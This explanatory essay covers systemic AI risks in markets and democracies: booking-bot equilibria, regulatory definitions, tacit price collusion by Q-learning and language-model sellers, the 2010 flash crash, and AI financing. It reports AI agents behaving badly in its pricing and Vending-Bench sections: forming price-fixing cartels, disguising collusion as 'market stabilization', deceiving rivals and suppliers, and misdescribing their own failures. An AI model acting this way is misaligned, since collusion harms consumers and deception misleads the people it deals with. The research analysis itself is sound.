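# Systemic AI risks in markets and democracies, and why benchmarks cannot measure them

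## What is a systemic AI risk?

A systemic AI risk is a risk of harm that arises from how many actors, AI systems and institutions interact, rather than from the failure of one system. For example, prices might rise because many sellers' pricing programs respond to one another, or a public office might receive more applications than it can handle because AI has made them easy to write. The term came to AI from banking, and lawmakers and researchers now use it in senses different enough to cause confusion. A small example about restaurants illustrates most of the ideas needed to distinguish these senses.

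### A table for dinner

In *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, a talk on testing advanced AI, Google DeepMind researcher Leibo (2024) gave the example of Granary Square in London, where a table for dinner can be hard to get. A diner there might ask an AI assistant to request tables at many restaurants at once, keep the best booking it gets and cancel the rest. One person doing this causes little trouble, but if everyone does it, restaurants can no longer rely on their booking lists and have to respond, perhaps by charging a cancellation fee or refusing phone reservations. The convention that a stranger can hold a table with a free call then ends, even though no assistant has malfunctioned. As Leibo pointed out, people could always have made all those calls themselves; the convention lasted only because doing so was tedious.

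Game theorists would call the old convention an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that persists because no one gains by departing from it alone. It breaks down when an assistant can make calls with no effort from the diner. Suppose that nine in ten booking requests succeed, each independently of the others. A second request then raises a diner's chance of a table from 90% to 99%, which is hardly worth another ten minutes on the phone but is worth having if an assistant makes the call. If other people's spare bookings fill the lists, so that only half of all requests succeed, a second request raises the chance from 50% to 75%. The gain is now 25 percentage points instead of 9, so hoarding by some diners has nearly tripled what the rest can gain by doing the same.

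That is a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and strengthens or weakens the original change. Here it strengthens the change. A cancellation fee creates a loop that weakens the change, because more cancellations lead restaurants to raise the fee, and a higher fee discourages spare bookings.

The example also involves an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. The spare booking harms the restaurant left with an empty table and the diner it turned away, but not the person who booked or the company that built the assistant.

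Leibo calls the general danger "equilibrium selection risk". Norms and institutions depend on how much money, time or effort various actions take, often in ways that nobody notices until it changes. A technology that changes that amount can push everyone into a different and worse pattern. Leibo illustrates this with a game that has three equilibria, in which each player's payoff is 1, 2 or 3. The players start at 2, and technology can move them down to 1 or up to 3. Leibo calls the move up an "equilibrium opportunity". Restaurants that take deposits, for example, might well prefer them to the old free call.

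Going back may be hard, though. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), including Leibo, argue that a new system's timing, scale and interface may determine which equilibrium a society reaches, and that habits and infrastructure can then lock it in. They also tell a harsher version of the restaurant story, set in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings, the restaurants' own AI overbooks in response, and pricing algorithms react to the false demand. Hundreds of people go without dinner while tables in supposedly full restaurants stand empty.

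Some of this is already happening. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reported in November that British restaurants were struggling with automated reservation requests as Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, the booking platform Resy has banned bots outright, and some British owners are going back to the telephone, the opposite of what Leibo guessed. Taking bookings by phone may not keep bots out, though. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the French restaurant Bouchon Racine, answered a call from a realistic voice that, when asked, said it was "an AI booking process". Fees also have a precedent in Resy's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud*, where a restaurateur describes a booking fee as a response to older bots that grab tables for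 resale. These anecdotes are good evidence that restaurants have begun to change their rules, but not of how much anyone has lost.

### What markets and democracies take for granted

Dinner reservations matter little, but larger institutions also rest on costs that nobody designed.

A market turns wants into outcomes mainly through prices. If more people want bicycles, shops can charge more for them. The higher price attracts new makers, and competition among makers pushes it back towards the cost of production. Wages work the same way: a hospital that needs nurses has to pay enough to attract them, and what the nurses buy with their pay influences what others produce. Nobody has to plan this, but it does require certain conditions. Trivedi and colleagues list several: transaction costs must be low, rights clear and externalities manageable, and people must accept the results as broadly fair.

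Markets also depend on facts about human effort that rarely appear in such lists. Employers need workers, which gives workers bargaining power. Sellers who want to collude to keep prices high have usually had to talk to one another, which is slow, often illegal and likely to leave evidence.

In a democracy, citizens vote to decide who governs. Taxes pay for the government and give it a reason to care whether citizens prosper. Voters and politicians find out what is going wrong through public debate. Public administration (the offices that issue permits, pay benefits and hear complaints) applies the law to individual cases. Trivedi and colleagues stress that legal procedures must be open so that people affected by a decision can contribute what they know, contest the outcome and demand reasons.

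Some institutions also depend on actions taking effort. A thousand letters to a ministry carry weight because a thousand people each took the time to write one, and a complaints office hires enough staff for the number of complaints people normally bother to make. Leibo's "more consequential" example is misinformation, which anyone can now produce in unlimited quantities for any agenda. Leibo asks whether the present equilibrium depended on misinformation being hard to produce.

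The effort of writing a formal appeal silences people who write badly or cannot pay a lawyer, so an assistant that drafts appeals for them helps democracy. But when everyone uses that assistant, it changes what a large number of appeals indicates and how long officials take to process them. If AI takes over enough of the work, spending and administration that now require people, humans could lose influence over markets and democratic institutions step by step, which researchers call gradual disempowerment.

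### From bank runs to the AI Act

Bankers and economists dealt with this kind of problem in bank runs long before AI. A bank lends out most of its deposits and keeps little cash. Depositors can safely leave their money in the bank as long as they expect others to do the same. Once they expect a rush, each does best to withdraw first, and a sound bank can fail within a day. Both outcomes are equilibria for the same bank with the same loans. The failure can then spread to other banks that were counting on its payments.

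In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) trace the term "systemic risk" from studies of the bank runs of the 1930s to a European Union regulation passed in 2010, after the financial crisis. The Lamfalussy Report of 1990 had brought the term into policy. They quote one of the most cited definitions, Kaufman and Scott's "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". This definition emphasizes the connections between parts, so a supervisor who inspected every bank separately and found each of them healthy could still miss a systemic risk.

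Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) brought a similar idea into the debate about AI under another name. *Thinking About Risks From AI* objected to sorting every danger into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it to do wrong, because both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. It proposed a "structural" perspective, which looks at how a technology shapes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. Its example was the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent account, the trains ran as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped to start the war and widen it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

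They also proposed a test, which is to ask whether the risk would have been much smaller if one person or company had behaved better. The answer is usually yes for an accident or a crime, but often no for a structural risk. They compare structural risks to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep can be more useful than asking what set off the slide. The restaurant case is structural by this test, because if one company taught its assistant to make only one booking at a time, its customers would get fewer tables and the hoarding would continue.

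The European Union's AI Act, which made "systemic risk" a legal category for AI, defines the term differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, for example, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Another article of the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The 2026 amendments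 added wording to *Article 3* on safety components and small companies but did not change either definition.

So the Act defines systemic risk by what a model can do, while the banking tradition defines it by how the parts of a system affect one another. The glut of bookings in the restaurant example would probably fall outside the Act's definition, however many restaurants it hurt, because it is not specific to the most advanced models. Models well behind the best can also make twenty phone calls in a passable voice.

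Hacker and colleagues call the Act's link between systemic risk and the most advanced models a conceptual error. They consider three readings of "specific": the type of risk must exist only in the leading models, the leading models must make it markedly worse, or it must merely stem from abilities that those models happen to have. They conclude that the second reading fits the law best, although they would have preferred something broader. Oddly, this reading means that an older model can drop out of the category when better ones appear, even though people use it exactly as before and it poses the same dangers. They accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to place duties only on the biggest developers, such as a clear rule or less paperwork for small firms. But they object that the Act presents this choice about whom to regulate as a statement about where systemic risk comes from.

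Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage reproduced in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), does mention "the effects of interaction and tool use" and events that set off chain reactions across a city or a whole field of activity. But it treats these as things a model might cause. The EU's Code of Practice, which guides developers on their duties, focuses on a shorter list of dangers.

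Researchers also disagree about what the term means. Uuk and colleagues adopted the Act's definition, took it to mean large-scale threats to societies or economies, and sorted 86 academic papers into 13 categories of risk. One category is loss of control over AI that acts against human interests, which can involve only one system and its makers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use the term only for risks from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and note in a footnote that the EU uses it differently. They discuss risks to labour markets and human autonomy as systemic, but classify loss of control as a malfunction.

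From here on, "systemic risk" has the interaction sense given at the start, and "systemic risk under the AI Act" has the legal sense. The interaction sense keeps the term's meaning from finance. It also leaves open whether testing a model can reveal the risk, whereas defining the risk by the model's capabilities partly assumes that it can.

A definition based on interaction is somewhat loose, since nearly every social effect of a technology involves interaction of some kind. Hacker and colleagues narrow it with four criteria: the scale of the damage, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it may be irreversible, and whether the system is so interconnected that failures spread in ways no one can fully predict. Overbooked restaurants illustrate the mechanism, but the harm is small and easily reversed.

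### Misuse, misalignment and overlap

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides the dangers of AI by cause. Misuse means people deliberately use AI to do harm. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what humans intended, even if its makers and users meant well. Systemic risks emerge when AI becomes part of larger social, economic and political systems, even if no single AI system behaves badly.

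Restaurant bookings can illustrate misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. Someone who uses bots to grab tables and resell them is misusing AI. An assistant told to book a table honestly is misaligned if it invents a medical emergency to get one. The risk is systemic when a million honest assistants each do what a reasonable customer asked and together overload the booking system. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a system can conform perfectly to its specification, including the values it specifies, and still make things worse once it acts among others that adapt to it.

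Giving assistants properly specified values, so that they care about restaurants too and refuse to hoard, might work if every company did it and every customer put up with it. Trivedi and colleagues argue that when other parties keep adapting, a correct objective no longer separates success from failure, and that the better question is which arrangements can last. But the line between systemic risk and misalignment is thin in their own story. Its reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings, and a developer who had trained an assistant to be truthful would call that misalignment, whatever the competitive pressure behind it. Leibo's original version is a cleaner example because it needs no lies.

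Grey and Segerie say that most risks combine several causes, and that competitive pressure can cause misalignment by making developers rush. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a purely technical accident. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow that more and better engineers might have helped, but reducing the risk also meant changing the pressures on them.

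## How can AI systems that each do their job harm a market?

Pricing software may let sellers keep prices high without the communication that collusion has usually required. If each shop uses a program to find its most profitable price, and each program has access to the other shops' prices, the programs may settle on high prices without exchanging messages. Economists call this tacit collusion, which means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Competition law generally forbids such agreements, so it is hard to apply when there isn't one.

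In financial markets, many programs that each follow a reasonable rule can all sell at once and push an asset's price far below what anyone thinks it is worth.

### How a program learns to punish price cuts

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated a market in which four sellers offer similar products that cost 1.00 each to make. Buyers tend to choose the cheaper products, and some buy nothing if all the prices are high. In the competitive equilibrium, where each seller sets its best price given what the others charge, all four charge about 1.33 and each earns a profit of 0.08 per period. A single company that owned all four would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 per period on each product.

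If all four sellers charge 2.05 and one cuts its price to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, a gain of 0.14, while each rival's profit falls to 0.08. But if the others respond by dropping to the competitive price, the first seller earns 0.12 less per period than it did before the cut, so two periods of the price war more than cancel its gain. Economists call this response punishment, and the threat of it can keep prices high as long as sellers care enough about later profits and can see what their rivals charge.

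Nobody has to write the punishment into the software. Many of the early experiments used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error, in which the program keeps a table. Each row is a situation, namely the prices that everyone charged last period, and each column is a price the program could charge now. The number in each cell estimates the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profits counting for a little less than earlier ones. After every period the program corrects the cell it has just used. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the rule:

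Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s is the situation, p the price charged, π the profit earned and s′ the situation that results. The "max" term is the largest number in the row for s′. In the experiments, α, which sets how far one new result shifts the old estimate, was 0.15. The discount factor δ, the weight of next period's profit relative to this period's, was 0.95.

At first the program and its rivals charge mostly random prices, so the rivals do not react to a cut and cutting looks very profitable. In Lee's market, with δ at 0.95, charging 1.50 forever while the others stayed at 2.05 would be worth 6.8 in total, against 4.0 for staying at 2.05 with them. But each rival is also filling in the row for having just been undercut. A high price earns little in that row, so the rival learns to charge a low one. Once the rivals answer cuts with low prices, a cut leads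 to a row where even the best number is low, and the last term of the formula then lowers the value in the cell for cutting. If the rivals stayed at the competitive price for good after the cut, it would be worth only about 1.9. Occasional random moves bring the sellers back to high prices together, the tables record how profitable that is, and the program stays there.

Calvano and colleagues (2020) made this result famous with two Q-learning sellers. Lee reports that their programs responded to a price cut with a price war, then returned to the high price. The return matters because a program that was simply bad at finding low prices would not be expected to start a price war and then raise its price again. Not everyone accepts this interpretation. Lee cites later work in which similar prices arose because the programs stopped experimenting too early, and other work in which programs that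 also learned from the profits they would have made at other prices could end up competing.

Q-learning sellers were also impractical. Keppo and colleagues trained theirs until the best choice in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. For a shop that changes its prices once a day, that would take more than 270 years. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that competitors may also be able to exploit Q-learning sellers.

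To compare experiments, economists use the profit-gain index:

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn as much as a monopoly would. In Lee's market, an average profit of 0.14 gives an index of about 0.5. If prices go well above the monopoly level, customers leave, profits drop and the index falls, so a low index does not always mean low prices.

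### What language models do with prices

Fish and colleagues (2024) ran Calvano's market without the long training. They put GPT-4 in charge of both sellers for 300 periods and told it in ordinary English to maximise long-run profit. Each seller saw recent results and could leave short notes for itself. According to Lee, prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and the notes often included concerns about price wars. Seemingly harmless changes to the instruction's wording affected how high prices rose.

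Lee's own experiment extends this to four sellers and four models. The instructions did not mention undercutting, coordination or rivals' strategies, and the sellers could not communicate. Each combination of models ran 20 times for 200 periods. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for seven of the eleven combinations; the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
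|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT markets show how the index can mislead. In 14 of 20 runs, prices drifted to around 3.00, so buyers paid more than a cartel would have charged while the sellers earned very little. The sellers' notes contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay close to rivals. In four of the Gemini runs, prices froze at exactly 3.00, the price every Gemini seller had opened with, and the sellers described this costly mistake in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. These programs did their job badly, so the Claude markets are the clearer example of systems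 that serve their owners well and hurt everyone else.

It is less clear that punishment kept those prices up, because after the first 30 periods Claude and Gemini sellers responded to only about one in five new undercuts by cutting their own prices. A patient rival could exploit that, and DeepSeek sellers did. They earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT sellers. Gemini sellers opened and settled at the highest prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek sellers, so an investigator who assumed the top earner was the ringleader would accuse the wrong seller.

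Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as its settings allowed, so the ranking is weak evidence about stronger models. It may also not hold for the same models in a different set-up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), sellers offer identical goods and the one with the lowest price gets every customer. Language models that saw the raw history of their rival's prices and chose a price every period kept prices high. Others saw only a summary of their own profits and chose the probability of charging each price once every 25 periods. These models moved towards competitive pricing when they faced each other. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine how a company deploys a model, as well as the model and its instructions.

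Their results for older pricing software are more reassuring. When they paired seven standard learning programs in every combination, nearly all the markets ended close to the competitive price. The main exception was a method that favours prices it has not yet tried enough; two sellers using it stayed close to the highest price allowed.

Language models also sometimes collude openly when they can communicate. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often.

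The next model, Claude Fable 5, reversed the improvement. It was the only model to propose price-fixing in the five Arena games in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one run it wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered passing a pricing agreement off as "market stabilization". Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. So whether Opus 4.8 joined a cartel in those games depended on which other models were selling, and a test of Opus 4.8 alone would have missed this. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

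These agreements do not always hold. In a game that Reece (2026) recounts from a TechCrunch report, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to sell drinks for no less than $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among those three models, although all three deceived their suppliers. Four games are too few to show that newer models no longer fix prices. Emailed offers to fix prices are easy to find, unlike the silent collusion in Lee's markets.

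### Would it survive outside the laboratory?

Keppo and colleagues think tacit collusion among language models is fragile, because real companies differ in ways that most experiments rule out. They started with two identical sellers run by a version of DeepSeek-R1, both told to value future profit, and prices settled 22% above the competitive level. When one seller cared only about immediate profit, the increase shrank to 10%. When one could not see the other's past prices, it shrank to 7%. Against a Q-learning seller, the language model tried to keep prices steady but stopped when the other seller did not cooperate, and prices ended up only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. But when a larger and a smaller version of the same model competed, prices were still 21% above that level, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following.

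The number of sellers also affected prices, though not linearly. Three sellers raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%. This fits the old idea that larger cartels are harder to hold together, but Lee's four Claude sellers still captured 79% of the possible gain. The number of competitors needed to protect buyers may therefore depend on which model the sellers use.

Mixing models doesn't reliably protect a market either. The profit-gain index averaged 0.31 across Lee's mixed markets and 0.40 when every seller used the same model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding Gemini tended to raise the index, and adding Claude tended to lower it. The market with one seller using each model looked much more competitive than the rest, but that result is weaker after accounting for the seven mixtures Lee tested. Keppo and colleagues saw collusion collapse when they paired a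 language model with a completely different kind of program, but those two differ much more than two companies' chatbots do.

The price increases may also be harder to disrupt with better models. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their tests with GPT-5-mini, identical patient sellers raised prices by 57%. Hiding one seller's price history from the other reduced the increase to 42%, a drop of about a quarter, compared with two-thirds in the original tests. They ran each GPT-5-mini test only five times.

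The simplest remedy would be to tell the software not to collude. When GPT-5-mini received this instruction, prices fell below the competitive level, nearly to cost. But Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which companies chose quantities instead of prices. In that experiment, a written prohibition did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Even if an instruction works, the companies that would have to write it profit from leaving it out, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that a regulator could check for it.

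The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations using pricing software that predates language models. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied places where two stations competed locally. According to Lee's summary, profit margins rose after both stations had adopted the software but not when only one had. If the software had merely been better at judging what drivers would pay, a station should have gained from adopting it alone. The pattern therefore fits tacit collusion, though we cannot tell from margins alone how the programs kept prices up.

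The American case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is closer to one of competitors sharing an adviser. Keppo and colleagues report that the Justice Department's settlement targeted the use of competitors' non-public information in pricing algorithms. They regard their own experiment with unequal data as support for that approach, but the support is indirect because they hid a rival's past prices from a seller, and in most shops those prices are public. The settlement also leaves open how much the software raised rents. Restricting data can also do harm. Rental records that reveal competitors' prices also reveal what tenants are willing to pay, and Keppo and colleagues cite work in which limiting data on willingness to pay harmed consumers.

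The experiments show that ordinary commercial models can keep prices high without being told to collude, and the petrol study suggests that simpler software has already done so. Nobody has comparable field data for language models yet because, according to Keppo and colleagues, companies started using them for pricing too recently.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Prices in a shop can stay too high for years without anyone noticing, but in finance, interacting programs have done their most visible damage within minutes.

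On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, an American fund manager began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. A futures contract is a promise to buy or sell later at a set price, and funds often sell them to protect against a fall in share prices. The manager used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price.

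Tying sales to trading volume is normally cautious, because the seller waits until the market is busy enough to absorb them. That afternoon, many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began selling what they had bought, often to one another. According to the US regulators who investigated, these traders exchanged about 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

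All that trading counted as volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the fund's program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If traders then passed the same contracts among themselves twice as fast, it would aim to sell 1,800. So the program sold faster as real buyers became scarcer. Falling prices led other automated traders to sell or stop trading, which left even fewer buyers. The fund had once taken more than five hours to complete a sale of similar size, but this one took about 20 minutes.

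The disruption spread to individual shares when firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell them withdrew. Some orders could then be filled only at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, so some shares in large companies sold for a penny and others for $100,000. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, about 9%. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and most prices recovered within half an hour.

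Explanations of the crash still differ. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with misleading other traders by placing large orders and planning to cancel them. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but it is uncertain how much those orders contributed. The crash is also a borderline case under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk, because a price limit in one fund's program might have prevented it. Still, when the other firms' programs bought, sold or withdrew, they were mostly doing what their owners wanted.

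### Herding, speed and monoculture

None of those programs resembled today's AI. If banks and funds hand more decisions to language models and other learning systems, three properties of these systems could make a similar crash more likely or more severe.

Herding means that traders copy one another's trades instead of acting on their own information. Copying can be sensible for each trader, because other people's trades may reflect information that the trader lacks. But if everyone copies, one early error can move the whole market, and later traders mistake the movement for evidence.

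Fast trading leaves people less time to step in. When a price falls for no good reason, bargain hunters usually stop the fall by buying. But they first have to notice the fall, decide that it is a mistake and find the money, and trading programs can finish a round of selling long before then.

In a monoculture, many actors rely on the same or very similar models, so their errors coincide. This can look like herding, but it can happen without traders watching one another. If a hundred funds ask the same model about the same news, they may all sell because they all received the same advice.

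Borrowed money makes simultaneous selling worse. A fund might own $100 million of shares, owe $90 million and have promised its lenders to hold shares worth no more than ten times its own capital. If the shares lose 2%, the fund owns $98 million and its capital shrinks from $10 million to $8 million. It can now hold only $80 million of shares, so it has to sell $18 million worth, nearly a fifth of what it owns. Other buyers can easily absorb that from one fund. But if a hundred funds hold the same shares on similar advice, their sales push the price down again, which forces more sales.

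A slower version of the loop can develop in lending. Suppose one bank's model wrongly rates restaurants as bad risks. Their owners can borrow from another bank, and the first bank loses good customers and may learn from the mistake. But if every bank uses the same model, the owners cannot borrow anywhere and some restaurants close. The closures then enter the data and appear to confirm that the model was right.

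Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and two co-authors describe many of these dangers in a 2025 report for the advisory scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors the stability of the financial system. *AI and Systemic Risk*, Cecchetti and Lumsdaine's summary of the report, links features of AI to five long-standing sources of financial trouble, including excessive borrowing, investments that many institutions share, and services with no alternative supplier. Institutions that use similar models can end up holding the same investments and reacting in the same way. When many banks rely on a few AI providers, one failure could affect many of those banks at once. Cecchetti and Lumsdaine add that AI may cope badly with rare events because it learns from past data, and that good early results may lead people to trust it too much and take bigger risks.

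The report describes what could go wrong but does not estimate how likely any of it is. It urges authorities to find out how widely the financial sector uses AI, which suggests that nobody knows this well enough to quantify the danger. It also treats some of the more dramatic possibilities, such as complete human dependence on AI, as hypothetical.

Lee's pricing experiment hints at how AI traders might herd, although its sellers traded goods, not shares. The GPT sellers mostly kept their prices close to their rivals', so the market price followed whichever of them had moved last. In most runs it drifted far above any sensible level, and in two it fell below cost. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep prices from settling in most runs. Claude and Gemini sellers, by contrast, largely stopped reacting to others once prices had settled. AI traders might therefore herd much more or much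 less than people do, depending on which model they use and what information it receives.

AI trading programs may follow the crowd less than human fund managers do. Managers sometimes copy each other because they could lose their jobs for being wrong alone, a risk that programs don't face. A program can also keep weighing its own information while the people around it panic. But this independence protects the market only if the programs differ, because copies of the same model will make the same mistake at the same time even if each ignores the others.

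### The money behind the boom

The most prominent financial warning about AI in late 2026 concerns the borrowing that pays for data centres and chips, rather than how banks use AI. In November the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put "circular financing" among AI companies at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026). Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said the world economy was "standing on one leg", meaning AI.

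Financing is circular when a company puts money into a customer that then spends some of it on the company's own products. A chipmaker might invest in an AI developer that promises to buy its chips. According to Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, the IMF's October stability report examined 14 such deals made since 2023. Large technology companies and other investors had provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt to financially weaker AI firms in return for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. The $1.4 trillion is promised spending, so it does not belong in the same total as the financing.

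The IMF calls the problem "wrong-way risk". If the chipmaker's customer fails, the chipmaker's investment in it loses value just as the expected orders disappear, whereas a company that sells to many unrelated customers can survive the failure of one. The large data-centre companies are also borrowing much more. Stan reports that they now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, compared with less than 1% in 2024. Pension funds and insurers like to hold these bonds because they are relatively safe, so the losses could reach people who never chose to invest in AI.

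In the worst case the IMF modelled in October, disappointment with AI would lower US share prices by 20% in 2026 and leave world output 1.1% below its expected path by 2028. That loss is about a third of a normal year's growth, which would be a painful slowdown but well short of an economic collapse.

Georgieva's other remarks are milder than the headlines. She said the circular financing was still relatively small. In The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos “can be used to destroy the financial system”*, she counted an AI bust among "low probability, very high impact risks". EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026) reported that on 19 November she saw no major correction so far, though she expected "perhaps a little bit more" of one.

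The deals themselves can also be defended. Suppliers in many industries help their customers pay, and the arrangement is sound if the customers later earn enough from people outside the circle. But as Wilkins (2026) points out in *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*, when money goes round in a loop, it is hard to see how much of the demand comes from outside.

Any technology that attracted this much borrowed money could have created this investment risk, which would do the most harm if AI earned less than investors expect. The dangers of colluding shops and simultaneous selling grow as AI succeeds and more companies rely on it. A crash in AI shares might reduce these dangers for a while by slowing the spread of the software. But the investment risk and simultaneous selling could also occur together if banks that had lent heavily to AI companies were using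 similar models to decide when to sell.

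## Does competition reward AI that behaves worse?

Sellers who collude do harm by not competing, but fierce competition can also do harm if customers, voters or readers reward behaviour that is bad for them or for someone else.

Suppose an online shop uses AI to write many versions of its advertisements, tests them on visitors and keeps the ones that sell best. At first 1% of the advertisements exaggerate, and the ratio of exaggerated to plain advertisements grows by 5% in each round of testing. After 100 rounds, 57% exaggerate, although nobody at the shop asked for exaggeration and perhaps nobody noticed it. If the shop then trains its next model on the best-selling advertisements, the new model will exaggerate from the start.

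This is selection pressure, in which whatever wins customers, votes or attention survives and spreads, whether or not anyone wanted it. Campaigns apply it when they keep the messages that raise the most money, and news sites apply it when they keep the headlines that get the most clicks. It also acts on whole companies, because a shop that refuses to exaggerate may lose business to one that exaggerates.

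### Why two careful firms might both stop

Two hypothetical firms sell travel insurance through AI assistants. Each can pay staff to check the assistant's promises against the policy, or save the money. An unchecked assistant promises too much and takes customers from a careful rival. If both assistants promise too much, travellers stop believing them and fewer people buy insurance. The table gives invented yearly profits in millions of dollars.

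| | Firm B checks | Firm B does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A checks | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A earns 2, B earns 6 |
| Firm A does not check | A earns 6, B earns 2 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B checks, A earns 6 by not checking and 4 by checking. If B doesn't check, A again does better without checks, earning 3 instead of 2. The same holds for B, so both firms stop checking and earn 3 each, although they would each earn 4 if both checked.

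Liability could change this. If a firm that skips the checks would pay more than $2 million a year on average in fines and damages, it makes more money by running them, whatever its rival does. A $10 million fine is enough only if a firm that skips the checks has more than a one-in-five chance of paying it each year.

Reputation could also help, because the firms compete again every year. A firm that stops checking gains $2 million at once but loses $1 million in every later year if its rival stops too. The same threat of punishment can keep prices high among sellers, but here it would protect buyers. The threat works less well for checking than for pricing, because firms can usually see a rival's prices but not its checks. The simplest remedy would be for travellers to know which assistant is reliable, because the careless firm would then win no extra customers.

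The table also leaves out the travellers who find out in a foreign hospital that they aren't covered. If careless selling harmed only these travellers and never reduced sales, the firms would have no reason to want a rule against it.

### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training AI to win customers, votes and likes also makes it less honest. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that forces everyone to sacrifice something they value.

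The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models turned Amazon product descriptions into one-paragraph sales pitches, real candidates' biographies into short campaign speeches, and news articles into social media posts meant to collect likes. The instructions for all three tasks required the models to stay faithful to the source.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 characters. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts on them and picked one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. The first, rejection fine-tuning, discards the message that lost the vote and trains the model to produce messages like the winner. The second, which they call text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

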